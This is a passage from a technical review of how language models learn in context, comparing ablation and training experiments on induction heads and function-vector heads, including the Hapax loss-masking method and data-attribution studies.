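However, the scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on function-vector score. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads, so the top 2% is about 20 heads, and a head at the 90th to 95th percentile ranks between 50th and 100th. Removing the top 20 induction heads from such a model therefore removes few of the strongest function-vector heads, but removing the top 200 may remove most of them.

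Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads by mean ablation, with random removal as a control. They then repeated the experiment, but when removing induction heads, they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads and removed the next-ranked induction heads instead. When removing function-vector heads, they kept the top 2% of induction heads.

| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
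|---|---|---|
| Top induction heads | Falls more than with random removal | – |
| Top function-vector heads | Falls further, especially in larger models | – |
| Induction heads, sparing the top function-vector heads | Close to random removal above 1 billion parameters | Larger effect in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | Still falls substantially | Smaller effect in those models |

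The gap in few-shot accuracy grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. The results for few-shot accuracy held up when Yin and Steinhardt used zero ablation or replaced each head's output with that of another random head.

The gap in token-loss difference instead shrank as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, neither kind of head affected this measure much more than random heads did. This is surprising because Olsson and colleagues attributed almost all of the token-loss difference in their small attention-only models to induction heads. The results don't strictly conflict, since the Pythia and GPT-2 models have MLPs, but those from the small models don't support extending the earlier result beyond attention-only models.

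### How shared heads create a false effect

A hypothetical model with 100 heads shows why leaving a few heads out of an ablation can change the result so much. Its few-shot accuracy depends only on function vectors and drops by 4 points for every 0.01 of function-vector score removed. The 93 heads not listed score zero on both measures.

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Function-vector score | Accuracy lost if removed |
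|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 points |
| B | 0.8 | 0.05 | 20 points |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | 0 points |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | 0 points |
| E | 0.2 | 0.04 | 16 points |
| F | 0.1 | 0.03 | 12 points |
| G | 0.1 | 0.02 | 8 points |

If a researcher removes three heads, the results are as follows. The top 2% on each ranking is two heads.

| Rule for choosing three heads | Heads removed | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
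| Top induction heads | A, B, C | 20 points |
| Top function-vector heads | B, E, F | 48 points |
| Top induction heads, sparing B and E | A, C, D | 0 points |
| Top function-vector heads, sparing A and B | E, F, G | 36 points |
| Random heads | Any | 1.7 points on average |

In the first row, removing the induction heads does about 12 times as much damage as removing random heads, but all of that damage comes from head B, which ranks high on both lists. Anyone who overlooked this overlap could take the row as strong evidence for induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies made this mistake, and that the effects those studies found came from induction heads that also behave like function-vector heads.

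### The same test in grown and looped models

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on three models in the 3-billion-parameter range, which they had trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first is an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. They grew the second from four layers to 36 during training by repeatedly duplicating four layers from its middle, and each copy then trained independently. The third is a looped model with 28 distinct layers. It runs one block of eight layers twice in each pass, so it also applies 36 layers.

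In all three models, removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot scores more, and removing induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more, when the top heads of the other kind were left in place. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the heads, removing induction heads hurt both measures more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends partly on how it gets its depth. They trained each model only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

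The grown model ended training with higher prefix-matching scores and lower function-vector scores than the ordinary model. This may be because duplication copies induction heads. Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descend from two heads that were already strong when it had four layers.

Kapl and colleagues also measured the loss at every token position after removing 9% of the heads. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a similar amount at most positions. Removing induction heads raised it less early in the text, but the increase grew with position. In the grown and looped models, this increase eventually exceeded the one from removing function-vector heads, but in the ordinary model it remained smaller even at late positions.

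This changes how to interpret the token-loss difference result. Suppose removing function-vector heads raises the loss by 0.30 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, while removing induction heads raises it by 0.05 nats at the 50th and 0.15 nats at the 500th. The token-loss difference stays the same without the function-vector heads and falls by 0.10 nats without the induction heads, even though removing the function-vector heads raises the loss at the 500th token twice as much. A larger effect of induction heads on the token-loss difference therefore doesn't mean that they contribute more to predicting late tokens.

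Few-shot scores also improved during training in all three models, while the token-loss difference fell. The difference fell because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of later ones.

### Heads with two functions

Sparing the shared heads shows which heads matter, but not which of their functions matters. In the invented example, the 20 points come from head B's function vector, but the second table would be the same if they came from the head's ability to find and copy earlier answers.

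A single mechanism might even produce both scores. Suppose a head attends to the answers in the examples and copies them. In prompts about capital cities, its average output would favor the names of capitals in general. Inserting that output into a shuffled prompt could slightly raise the probability of the correct capital, which would give the head a function-vector score. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often favor the kind of word the task calls for. But they could not reconstruct a working vector from this information alone, so this kind of copying can't be the full explanation.

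The rule for sparing heads also favors function-vector heads. The function-vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, so sparing the top 2% removes from the test the heads that affect those answers most. Almost any group of heads would look less important after that. The prefix-matching score measures attention on random tokens, so sparing the top induction heads doesn't handicap function-vector heads in the same way. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing doesn't fix this, because a head that affects answers on 26 tasks probably also affects them on others.

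This criticism weakens the conclusion that induction plays no part in few-shot learning. It doesn't affect the narrower result that, in models above 1 billion parameters, many heads with strong prefix matching are about as dispensable for these tasks as random heads. High prefix matching is therefore a poor guide to which heads matter for few-shot tasks in large models.

To learn which function of a shared head matters, researchers would have to disable one function and leave the other intact. For instance, they could subtract only the part of the head's output that lies along the function vector, then check whether the head still copies random tokens and whether few-shot accuracy drops.

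Some tasks need both kinds of head, and others need heads of neither kind. Feucht and colleagues found that removing function-vector heads damages translation about as much as removing concept induction heads, although function-vector heads affect the language of the answer and concept induction heads affect its meaning. For a task like translation, the question of which kind drives performance has no good answer.

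*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "2 + 2 = 5". After 16 examples, the model solved 86% of new sums in this style. When the researchers removed six heads, it went back to ordinary addition and got every ordinary sum right. Those heads pass on the instruction to add one through a circuit built like the induction circuit, but none of them is a function-vector head.

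### Compensation and indirect effects

Ablating a head can also have a small effect because other parts of the model compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disable one attention layer, another layer often compensates in the same run. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of text. Many heads in later layers had a smaller effect when removed than their direct contribution would suggest, though the compensation was incomplete. If a head adds 2 to the correct token's logit, and later heads add an extra 1.5 once it is removed, the logit falls by only 0.5.

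Function-vector heads can have backups too. Compensation would have to be much stronger for induction heads than for function-vector heads to explain Yin and Steinhardt's results. Induction heads have slightly more layers after them that could compensate, but this difference seems too small to explain such a large gap.

Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads. Because top function-vector heads tend to score well on prefix matching, the model kept some fairly good induction heads, which might have made up for the loss of the stronger ones.

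Rankings by attention pattern can also miss parts of the induction mechanism. When Wang removed only a model's five induction heads, the model lost 60.8% of its copying. Removing their whole community raised the loss to 94.7%. In OLMoE, an open model, Xu found a head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token but never passed the test for induction heads. Removing it lowered accuracy on a copying task by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads. Removing 20% of all heads should remove many of these supporting heads too, so this objection applies mainly when researchers remove only a few.

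Induction heads could also affect the answer indirectly by passing information to function-vector heads in later layers. Ordinary ablation captures such effects because it changes the inputs to later heads. If the remaining function-vector heads depended heavily on the removed induction heads, few-shot accuracy should have fallen more. The small effect is therefore evidence against such heavy dependence in fully trained models.

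The few-shot test by Kapl and colleagues gives weaker evidence on this point. They replaced head outputs only at the last token of the prompt and at the tokens the model generated, so induction heads could still work normally while the model processed the examples. The function-vector score has the same limitation. A head that helps only at earlier positions, for example by linking each answer to its question, would score close to zero however important it was.

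### Why other studies found large effects

Crosbie and Shutova found large drops in few-shot accuracy after removing only 1% of heads, chosen by prefix matching. They did not control for heads that are both induction and function-vector heads. This overlap may explain part of the effect, since Yin and Steinhardt also found a drop when they didn't spare function-vector heads.

The choice of tasks probably also matters. Yin and Steinhardt classify 32 of their 45 tasks as abstractive, including translation, antonyms and country capitals. The model already knows most of these relations from training and mainly needs to identify the task, which is the information function vectors convey.

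Crosbie and Shutova's largest effects came from tasks with arbitrary labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", where looking back at similar examples and copying their labels would help much more. Induction heads could therefore be important for arbitrary labels but unimportant on average across Yin and Steinhardt's tasks. Repeating the "Foo" and "Bar" experiments while sparing the top function-vector heads would test this directly.

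Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, offer another explanation. They gave Llama-3-8B eight examples from each of seven classification datasets and removed 3% of its heads. They measured accuracy and the share of answers that were among the labels in the prompt. Removing the heads that push the output towards the possible labels in general lowered this share from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top induction heads had a very similar effect. Removing heads that favor the correct label over the others lowered accuracy by about 30 points but lowered this share by only about 10.

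Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads mainly help a model identify which answers are possible. This fits the idea of a head that copies all the labels without choosing between them. However, that role can't explain Crosbie and Shutova's results, because they compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels. A model that had lost only the ability to identify the possible labels would have scored just as well on their test.

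The studies may also have removed different heads. Yang and colleagues picked induction heads separately for each dataset, whereas Crosbie and Shutova and Yin and Steinhardt picked them using random tokens. Function-vector heads attend to example answers on few-shot prompts even when they fail the random-token test. A ranking based on few-shot prompts could therefore include many of them, and removing them would do more damage.

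### Do induction heads become function-vector heads?

In the Pythia models, induction heads appear near step 1,000 of training and function-vector heads only near step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt also traced individual heads through eight snapshots of each model. Many of the final function-vector heads had high prefix-matching scores earlier in training, some as high as those of the heads that remained induction heads. Their prefix-matching scores later declined as their function-vector scores rose. But the heads with the strongest prefix matching at the end of training had never had high function-vector scores.

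This finding describes how the heads that end up as function-vector heads behaved earlier in training. It doesn't imply that most early induction heads become function-vector heads, and many may lose their induction pattern for other reasons. In Xu's study, three early induction heads in Pythia 1B came to attend almost entirely to the first token of the text. Removing them soon after they formed lowered copying accuracy by 10.2 points, but removing them at the end of training had no effect.

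Xu's categories don't include function vectors, so some of these heads may also have become function-vector heads. But if heads often lose prefix matching anyway, its decline in a future function-vector head is weak evidence that one function replaced the other. The evidence would be stronger if the heads that end training as function-vector heads had been induction heads early on more often than other heads in the same layers.

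Yin and Steinhardt propose two explanations. The first is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. On this account, a model learns the simpler induction mechanism first, and some heads later switch to one that works better on few-shot tasks. This fits the order in which the two types appear, the one-way change from induction heads to function-vector heads, and the small effect of removing the remaining induction heads. It doesn't explain why some function-vector heads had low prefix-matching scores throughout training.

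The second explanation is that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism. Their prefix-matching scores would then fall because their attention is divided between more functions, even though they can still do induction. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing function-vector heads without significant prefix matching still hurts few-shot accuracy. But they excluded only the top 2% of induction heads, and the typical function-vector head is at the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching. Many of the heads they counted as free of induction may therefore still do some.

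The grown model of Kapl and colleagues gives slight evidence against the idea that induction heads simply turn into function-vector heads. Six of its twelve strongest function-vector heads descend from two heads in the original four-layer model, while most of its induction heads descend from a different two. The ancestors of the function-vector heads might still have gone through an induction phase.

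Yin and Steinhardt suggest further testing the first explanation by suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form. The experiment would have to suppress all the induction heads, since *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that when an intervention during training weakened some induction heads in a 160-million-parameter model, others grew stronger.

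## Changing the training signal

Experiments on a finished model can't show whether it needed induction heads to develop some other ability. Some heads matter only early in training, like the three that Xu traced in Pythia 1B. A finished model may also rely on induction heads for a task that it would have learned another way without them.

A direct test is to prevent, weaken or delay induction heads during training and see what else the model fails to learn. Şahin and colleagues cite research that found this kind of dependency in models that fill in missing words. An attention pattern reflecting grammatical structure had to appear before some grammatical abilities could develop.

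### Failed attempts to block the heads

Şahin and colleagues first tried to suppress the heads themselves, without success:

- They penalised prefix matching on random repeated sequences during training. The model avoided the pattern on those sequences but went on copying in natural text.
- They penalised prefix matching on the training text itself. The scores fell, but the model could still copy random tokens, because its heads learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position.
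- In a model with 160 million parameters, they reset the weights of every head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. The model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual.

The second result shows that a low prefix-matching score doesn't guarantee that a model has stopped copying, which matters for any experiment that penalises an attention pattern, as Aoyama and Wilcox did. As long as copying lowers the training loss, a model tends to learn some way to do it. Şahin and colleagues therefore removed the reward for copying rather than penalising an attention pattern.

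### How Hapax works

They call their method Hapax, after *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. It works as follows:

1. For each token in a training sequence, check whether the same token has already followed the same preceding token earlier in the sequence.
2. If it has, an induction head could have predicted it, so leave that token out of the loss.
3. Average the loss over the remaining tokens and update the weights as usual.

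In symbols, the set of masked positions is

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}.$$

In the sentence "Mrs Dursley met Mr Potter and Mrs Dursley thanked Mr Potter", where each word is one token, the first six words all count towards the loss. The table shows the other five.

| Word to predict | Word before it | Same pair earlier? | Counts towards the loss? |
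|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs | and | No | Yes |
| Dursley | Mrs | Yes | No |
| thanked | Dursley | No | Yes |
| Mr | thanked | No | Yes |
| Potter | Mr | Yes | No |

The masked words stay in the text, so the model can still use them to predict later words. The second "Mrs" counts toward the loss even though it is a repeat, because an induction head at "and" could not have predicted it.

Şahin and colleagues trained two billion-parameter models, one ordinary and one Hapax, on 41.7 billion tokens of text with the Pythia models' settings. The rule masked 31.7% of the tokens.

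### The effect on copying

At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. The Hapax model also did worse on nearly all the extractive few-shot tasks where the two models differed significantly. For example, when the task was to pick the first of three words, the ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time and the Hapax model 19.1%.

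The Hapax model might copy badly simply because it trains on a third fewer tokens. To check this, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model for 5,000 steps, masking the same number of tokens but choosing them at random. It repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the Hapax model at the same step. The Hapax model's poor copying therefore resulted from which tokens were masked. It seems to have regained some ability to copy later in training, since its accuracy was 86% below the ordinary model's at step 5,000 and 66% below at the end.

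Only one head in the Hapax model ever scored above 0.8 on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and its score rose gradually. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the Hapax model, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

The masking rule may explain these suppressing heads. A token counts towards the loss only if it has never followed the current token before. Whenever the loss counts, the tokens that an induction head would copy are therefore all wrong, and the best strategy is to find them and lower their probability. Hapax thus rewards avoiding repetition as well as removing the reward for copying, and a head that avoids repetition still needs prefix matching. Şahin and colleagues offer another reason for the remaining prefix matching, which is that some heads may tend towards it from initialisation. When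 they gave a randomly initialised model the output of a trained layer containing a previous-token head, its highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122 with no further training.

### Abstractive tasks without strong induction

The main test used 34 abstractive tasks with five examples per prompt. In some of these tasks the same few answers recur, so the right answer often appears among the examples by chance, and a model can copy it. Şahin and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which no example shared the question's answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

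| Tasks | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classification and multiple choice (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

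Overall, the Hapax model did about as well as the ordinary one on the standard prompts and better when the examples left out the right answer. But its tendency to avoid repetition affects both comparisons. In a few-shot prompt, the same symbol usually comes before every answer, so a model that avoids repeating what followed that symbol will avoid every answer in the examples. This lowers the Hapax model's score when the right answer is among them and raises it when all of them are wrong. On sentiment classification, it scored 17.4% on standard prompts, against 64.6% for the ordinary model. With the right answer excluded, it scored 36.8%, against 2.7%. The 7-point lead in the last row of the table therefore doesn't fairly measure how much better the Hapax model is at abstractive tasks.

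The fairest comparisons are in the second and fourth rows, where answers rarely recur and excluding those that do changes almost nothing. The Hapax model did better here too. It gave the correct past tense 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model. Avoiding earlier answers may rule out a few errors but can't produce the past tense. However, some of these answers reuse much of the question, as "apples" does for "apple", and Hapax still rewards repeating a single token in a new place.

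The timing also suggests that abstractive learning did not have to wait for strong induction heads. If it had, it should have started later in the Hapax model, but with the answer excluded, both models began to improve at about the same time. In two more pairs of models trained with other random seeds, the ordinary models' token-loss difference peaked at step 1,600, while abstractive accuracy in both the ordinary and Hapax models stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose.

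### The token-loss difference, recomputed

The same experiment gave a very different result for the token-loss difference. It jumped to 0.45 nats in the two additional ordinary models and then settled at 0.42. In the matching Hapax models, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then fell below zero, meaning these models predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th.

We can't conclude much from that drop alone, because more tokens repeat an earlier pair late in a text, and Hapax trains the model not to predict them. Şahin and colleagues therefore recomputed the difference using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On these texts, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump, and its token-loss difference did not differ significantly from the Hapax model's.

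This result shows that in ordinary training, the jump during the phase change comes almost entirely from tokens that literal copying can predict. If the looser induction that Olsson and colleagues proposed formed in the same period, it should have improved predictions of the remaining tokens too. Literal induction heads could still hide a small benefit, because they can only make wrong predictions on these tokens, and they make more of them late in a text, when more tokens have occurred before. Any gain from looser matching would have to offset that harm.

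### A stricter rule, and what remains untested

Exact matching misses near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a space before it. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained another model that also masked a token if it and the token before it were each similar to the corresponding token in an earlier pair. Two tokens counted as similar if their input embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.3. This rule masked 52.5% of the training tokens and reduced accuracy on random repetition by 89%.

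Abstractive accuracy fell to 10.9% on standard prompts and 12.8% with the answer excluded, compared with 20.6% and 15.1% for the ordinary model. The stricter model had the highest translation accuracy of the three models (7.9%) and named capital cities about as well as the ordinary model, but it scored zero on sentiment. The overall drop could mean that looser matching matters for abstractive tasks, or only that the model had too little left to learn from. Randomly masking the same share (52.5%) would help separate these explanations, but the random-masking control covered only the exact rule.

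A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave results similar to the main ones, with the Hapax model scoring 25.2% on standard prompts and the ordinary model 23.0%. The evidence still has clear limits:

- Hapax weakened induction without eliminating it. The model kept about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy on random repetition, and one head with strong prefix matching.
- Many scores are very low. The billion-parameter models translated only 4–6% of words and found 1–2% of antonyms, so the experiment says little about abilities that appear only in larger or better-trained models.
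- The main result comes from one seed per condition. The two further seeds used different hardware and numerical precision and ran for 18,000 steps.

### Removing looser repetition

Hapax still trains the model on looser repetition, and an earlier experiment suggests that few-shot learning depends on such repetition. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, looked for pairs of phrases in the same text that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". To find these pairs, they trained a model for one step on earlier phrases and checked whether this improved its prediction of the last token of a later phrase.

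They replaced that last token with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text. Few-shot accuracy, measured as points above chance, fell by 51% relative to models trained on clean text, averaged over four model sizes. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered it by about 2%. When they left exact repeats alone and altered only the looser pairs, accuracy still fell by 38%. When fine-tuned on 128 examples, the models trained on altered text learned the same tasks about as well as the random-replacement models, so they had mainly lost the ability to learn from the prompt.

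The looser pairs fit the pattern $[A^*][B^*] \ldots [A] \rightarrow [B]$, so this result is compatible with the broad form of the induction hypothesis. But Chen and colleagues didn't measure any heads, and other mechanisms could learn from the same pairs. They also used models that were already trained. Random replacements teach these models that a familiar pattern no longer holds. This is a harsher change than leaving tokens out of the loss, and it provides weaker evidence about how the ability first develops.

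### Adding copying data

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, then training that strengthens them might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* with a method called Bi-Induct. They inserted short snippets into the training text, each made of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. One variant reversed the copied tokens, and another mixed forward and reversed copies. The models had 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and models of the same size received the same number of updates.

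Few-shot scores didn't reliably improve. On 14 standard benchmarks, the differences were within the noise. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing one from a list, the models performed similarly at the two smaller sizes, but at a billion parameters the model trained only on natural text was clearly better.

Bi-Induct increased induction-head activity only at the two smaller model sizes, despite the abstract's claim that it "reliably increases induction-head activity". At those sizes, induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier than in the natural-text models, and slightly more heads showed induction activity. At a billion parameters, the natural-text model had 12 such heads and the best Bi-Induct model had 6. The largest models therefore don't show that extra induction activity fails to help, because the added data didn't produce any. At that size, the natural-text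 model had both more induction activity and higher few-shot scores on the simpler tasks.

Sabry and Belz then removed the top induction heads in each layer and, as a control, the same number of random heads. The table gives the relative change in score on the 19 simpler tasks.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | Copying snippets: induction heads removed | Copying snippets: random heads removed |
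|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads hurt the natural-text models most at every size. Sabry and Belz suggest that early copying practice leads several heads to learn the same function, so that they can compensate for one another. A model can therefore have more induction activity while depending less on any particular head.

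There are three reasons to read the table cautiously. They describe the removed heads as the top 2% in each layer, but no layer has more than 24 heads, so this probably means one head per layer, or 4–8% of all heads. Scores are also noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its score by 17%. Finally, they didn't exclude function-vector heads from removal, and Yin and Steinhardt found that this can make induction heads look more important than they are.

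The snippets also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. At a billion parameters, perplexity was 14.9 with snippets and 14.1 without. The snippets replaced some natural text, which could have cancelled any benefit from better copying.

### Speeding up and delaying induction heads

Other researchers changed when induction heads form by finding the training data that produce them. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) did this in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, using an estimate of how much each training sample $z$ affects a head:

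$$I(z) = -\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla f.$$

$f$ measures how strongly the head promotes the correct token on repeated random sequences, and $\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$ is the direction in which the sample's loss rises fastest. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the head's weights. A high score means training on the sample should strengthen the head's copying.

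The highest-scoring samples were full of repetition. They included XML, tables of data and meaningless strings that repeat the same few letters. The researchers retrained the models through the period in which induction heads form, either leaving out these samples (at most 10% of the total) or showing them twice. Leaving out the samples made the heads form later, and showing them twice made the heads form earlier. Leaving out or repeating random samples had no such effect.

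The researchers used a slightly different version of the token-loss measure, the average loss over roughly the first 50 tokens minus the loss at the 500th. It rose when they promoted induction heads and fell when they suppressed them. They call this direct causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, though they concede that confounders remain possible.

The data is a likely confounder, because highly repetitive samples would train any mechanism that exploits repetition. Leaving them out could therefore delay several mechanisms at once. The experiment also changes only when induction heads form. The heads eventually reached similar strength in all conditions, and they kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the critical period. We can't learn what a model without induction heads would lack by studying one that acquires them slightly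 late.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, came closer to preventing induction heads altogether, though in a tiny attention-only model with two layers and 3 million parameters. They measured how a small increase in the weight of each training token would affect each of the model's 16 heads. If $dh$ is a change in the token weights and $\chi$ is the table of these measured effects, the resulting change in the heads is

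$$d\mu = \chi\, dh.$$

Inverting this relation gives the change in token weights that should produce a desired change in the heads. For the induction circuit, this meant changing the weight of one group of tokens, mostly those that complete a repeated pair.

They trained four models at each of four weights. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With double or quadruple weight, they formed sooner and became stronger. Models trained normally usually had one induction head, while those trained with quadruple weight often had three. Previous-token heads responded similarly. The intervention was not perfectly targeted, because it also affected how heads responded to some other patterns, such as numbers and parts of words.

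Wang and Murfet measured circuit formation, not in-context learning. Their method shows that researchers can suppress induction more completely than Hapax did, but a model this small would be little use for testing few-shot abilities.

### Copying before combining

Models often learn to copy before they learn to do something more complex with a prompt, which might suggest that the second skill develops from the first. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this order in *From Copying to Composition*, using invented word endings. A prompt defines an ending for each of four properties, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then gives the example "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to complete "big many wug". A model that applies the definitions answers "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the closest example answers "wug-or-um".

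In OLMo-2-7B, an open model with public snapshots from training, the closest example initially influenced the answer most. Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the requested property became more influential. But accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model began to write the correct form unaided at about 3.6 trillion.

The researchers also continued training a smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, with a penalty on ten heads that favored the copied answer. The heads almost stopped attending to the ending they would have copied, but the model still never produced the correct form, so copying was not simply blocking an ability the model already had. A larger model in the same family did learn to produce the correct form when trained on synthetic documents that contained definitions of endings followed by requests for those endings.

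This doesn't show whether copying has to come first. The researchers added the penalty after the model had learned to copy, and they chose the heads by the answer each head favored, not by prefix matching. The order isn't fixed either. When they trained a model directly on the task, accuracy rose at the same time as the shift in influence, or before it.

### Conflicts and differences of measure

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the measures are side by side.

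| Intervention | Induction heads | Token-loss difference | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hapax (Şahin and colleagues) | Fewer and weaker | Falls below zero | Extractive falls, abstractive about the same |
| Leaving out or repeating influential samples (*Mechanistic Data Attribution*) | Later or sooner | Falls or rises | Not tested |
| Reweighting tokens (Wang and Murfet) | Almost none, or sooner and stronger | Not tested | Not tested |
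| Adding copied snippets (Sabry and Belz) | More active, except at 1 billion parameters | Not tested | No reliable gain |
| Replacing tokens in similar phrases (Chen and colleagues) | Not measured | Not tested | Falls by about half |

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* presents its results as support for the link between induction heads and in-context learning, while Şahin and colleagues conclude that the link is weaker than researchers had thought. In both experiments, the token-loss difference fell when induction was suppressed. The conclusions differ because only Şahin and colleagues tested abstractive few-shot tasks.

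The ablations by Sabry and Belz don't conflict with Hapax either. Their 19 tasks include choosing words from a list, which Hapax models also do badly. Also, a trained model can depend on induction heads for a task that a model trained differently learns without them.

The Hapax results are in tension with the experiment by Chen and colleagues. In GPT-2 Medium, accuracy at changing verb forms fell from 55.7 to 38.4 points above chance when they altered only the looser pairs, and to 28.2 when they could also alter exact repeats. Exact repeats therefore seem to support an abstractive skill. Yet the Hapax model, which was not trained to predict exact repeats, was better than the ordinary model at forming the past tense. The methods may explain the difference, since Chen and colleagues' random tokens corrupt the training text, while Hapax's masking leaves it intact. Training a model from scratch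 on the corrupted text would help settle this.

### Is induction a prerequisite?

Models with one to three billion parameters can develop the abstractive abilities that Şahin and colleagues tested without many strong induction heads or the usual phase change. Their results also weaken the conjecture that function-vector heads begin as induction heads. Function-vector heads still formed in the Hapax model, and removing them still reduced abstractive performance.

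Three possibilities remain. A little induction early in training may be enough for in-context learning, and Hapax left a little in place. Prefix matching may be the part of induction that matters, and Hapax preserved some of it in heads that suppress repetition. Or in-context learning may need a looser form of induction, which the exact-match rule doesn't target.

Models trained normally may also develop the same abilities differently from Hapax models. When Şahin and colleagues removed the two strongest previous-token heads, the ordinary model's accuracy fell almost to zero, while the Hapax models lost accuracy more gradually as more of these heads were removed. The ordinary model's abilities may therefore depend on parts of the induction circuit, while the Hapax model's are spread over other components. The Hapax results can show that a model can learn without strong induction heads, but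 they can't show that ordinary models do so.

A stronger test would combine the near-complete suppression that Wang and Murfet achieved with a model large enough for few-shot tasks. Researchers would also have to remove any remaining prefix-matching heads at several points in training, to check that a few weak ones were not responsible for the in-context learning.

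## Other mechanisms proposed for in-context learning

The Hapax models of Şahin and colleagues had few strong induction heads but still learned tasks whose answers weren't in the prompt, so at least some in-context learning can happen through other mechanisms. Researchers have proposed that a model runs a small learning algorithm on the examples in the prompt, that it infers which familiar task they show, or that it stores information at the labels and reads it later. Some of these proposals are alternatives to the induction account, while others describe the same process in different terms.

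### What a model computes and which parts compute it

Two accounts of in-context learning conflict only if they answer the same question differently. Researchers can ask what function a model computes from its prompt, what procedure it follows, or which heads and MLPs carry out the procedure. Different procedures and components can compute the same function, so knowing the function isn't enough to identify them.

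| Account | Main claim | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Latent-task inference | The model predicts as if it had weighed up which task the prompt shows | What function? |
| Implicit gradient descent | The model fits a small internal model to the examples | What procedure? |
| Storage at labels | Label tokens collect information that the last token reads | Where does information go? |
| Induction heads, function-vector heads | Certain heads match and copy, or carry a representation of the task | Which components? |

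The Markov-chain experiments of Edelman and colleagues show how different explanations of in-context learning can be compatible. In these experiments, Bayes' rule gives the ideal prediction, and the model approximates it by using an induction head to count which symbols followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

### Gradient descent on the examples

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that transformers do something equivalent to this while they read a prompt, without changing their own weights.

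In the simplest case, the prompt contains $N$ pairs of an input $x_i$ and an output $y_i$, and the rule to learn is $y = Wx$. Starting from $W = 0$, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate $\eta$, gives this prediction for a new input:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,\big(x_i^\top x_{\text{test}}\big).$$

An attention head without the softmax can compute exactly this. The new input is the query, the earlier inputs are the keys, and their outputs $y_i$ are the values. The head gives each $y_i$ a weight that depends on how similar its input is to the new one.

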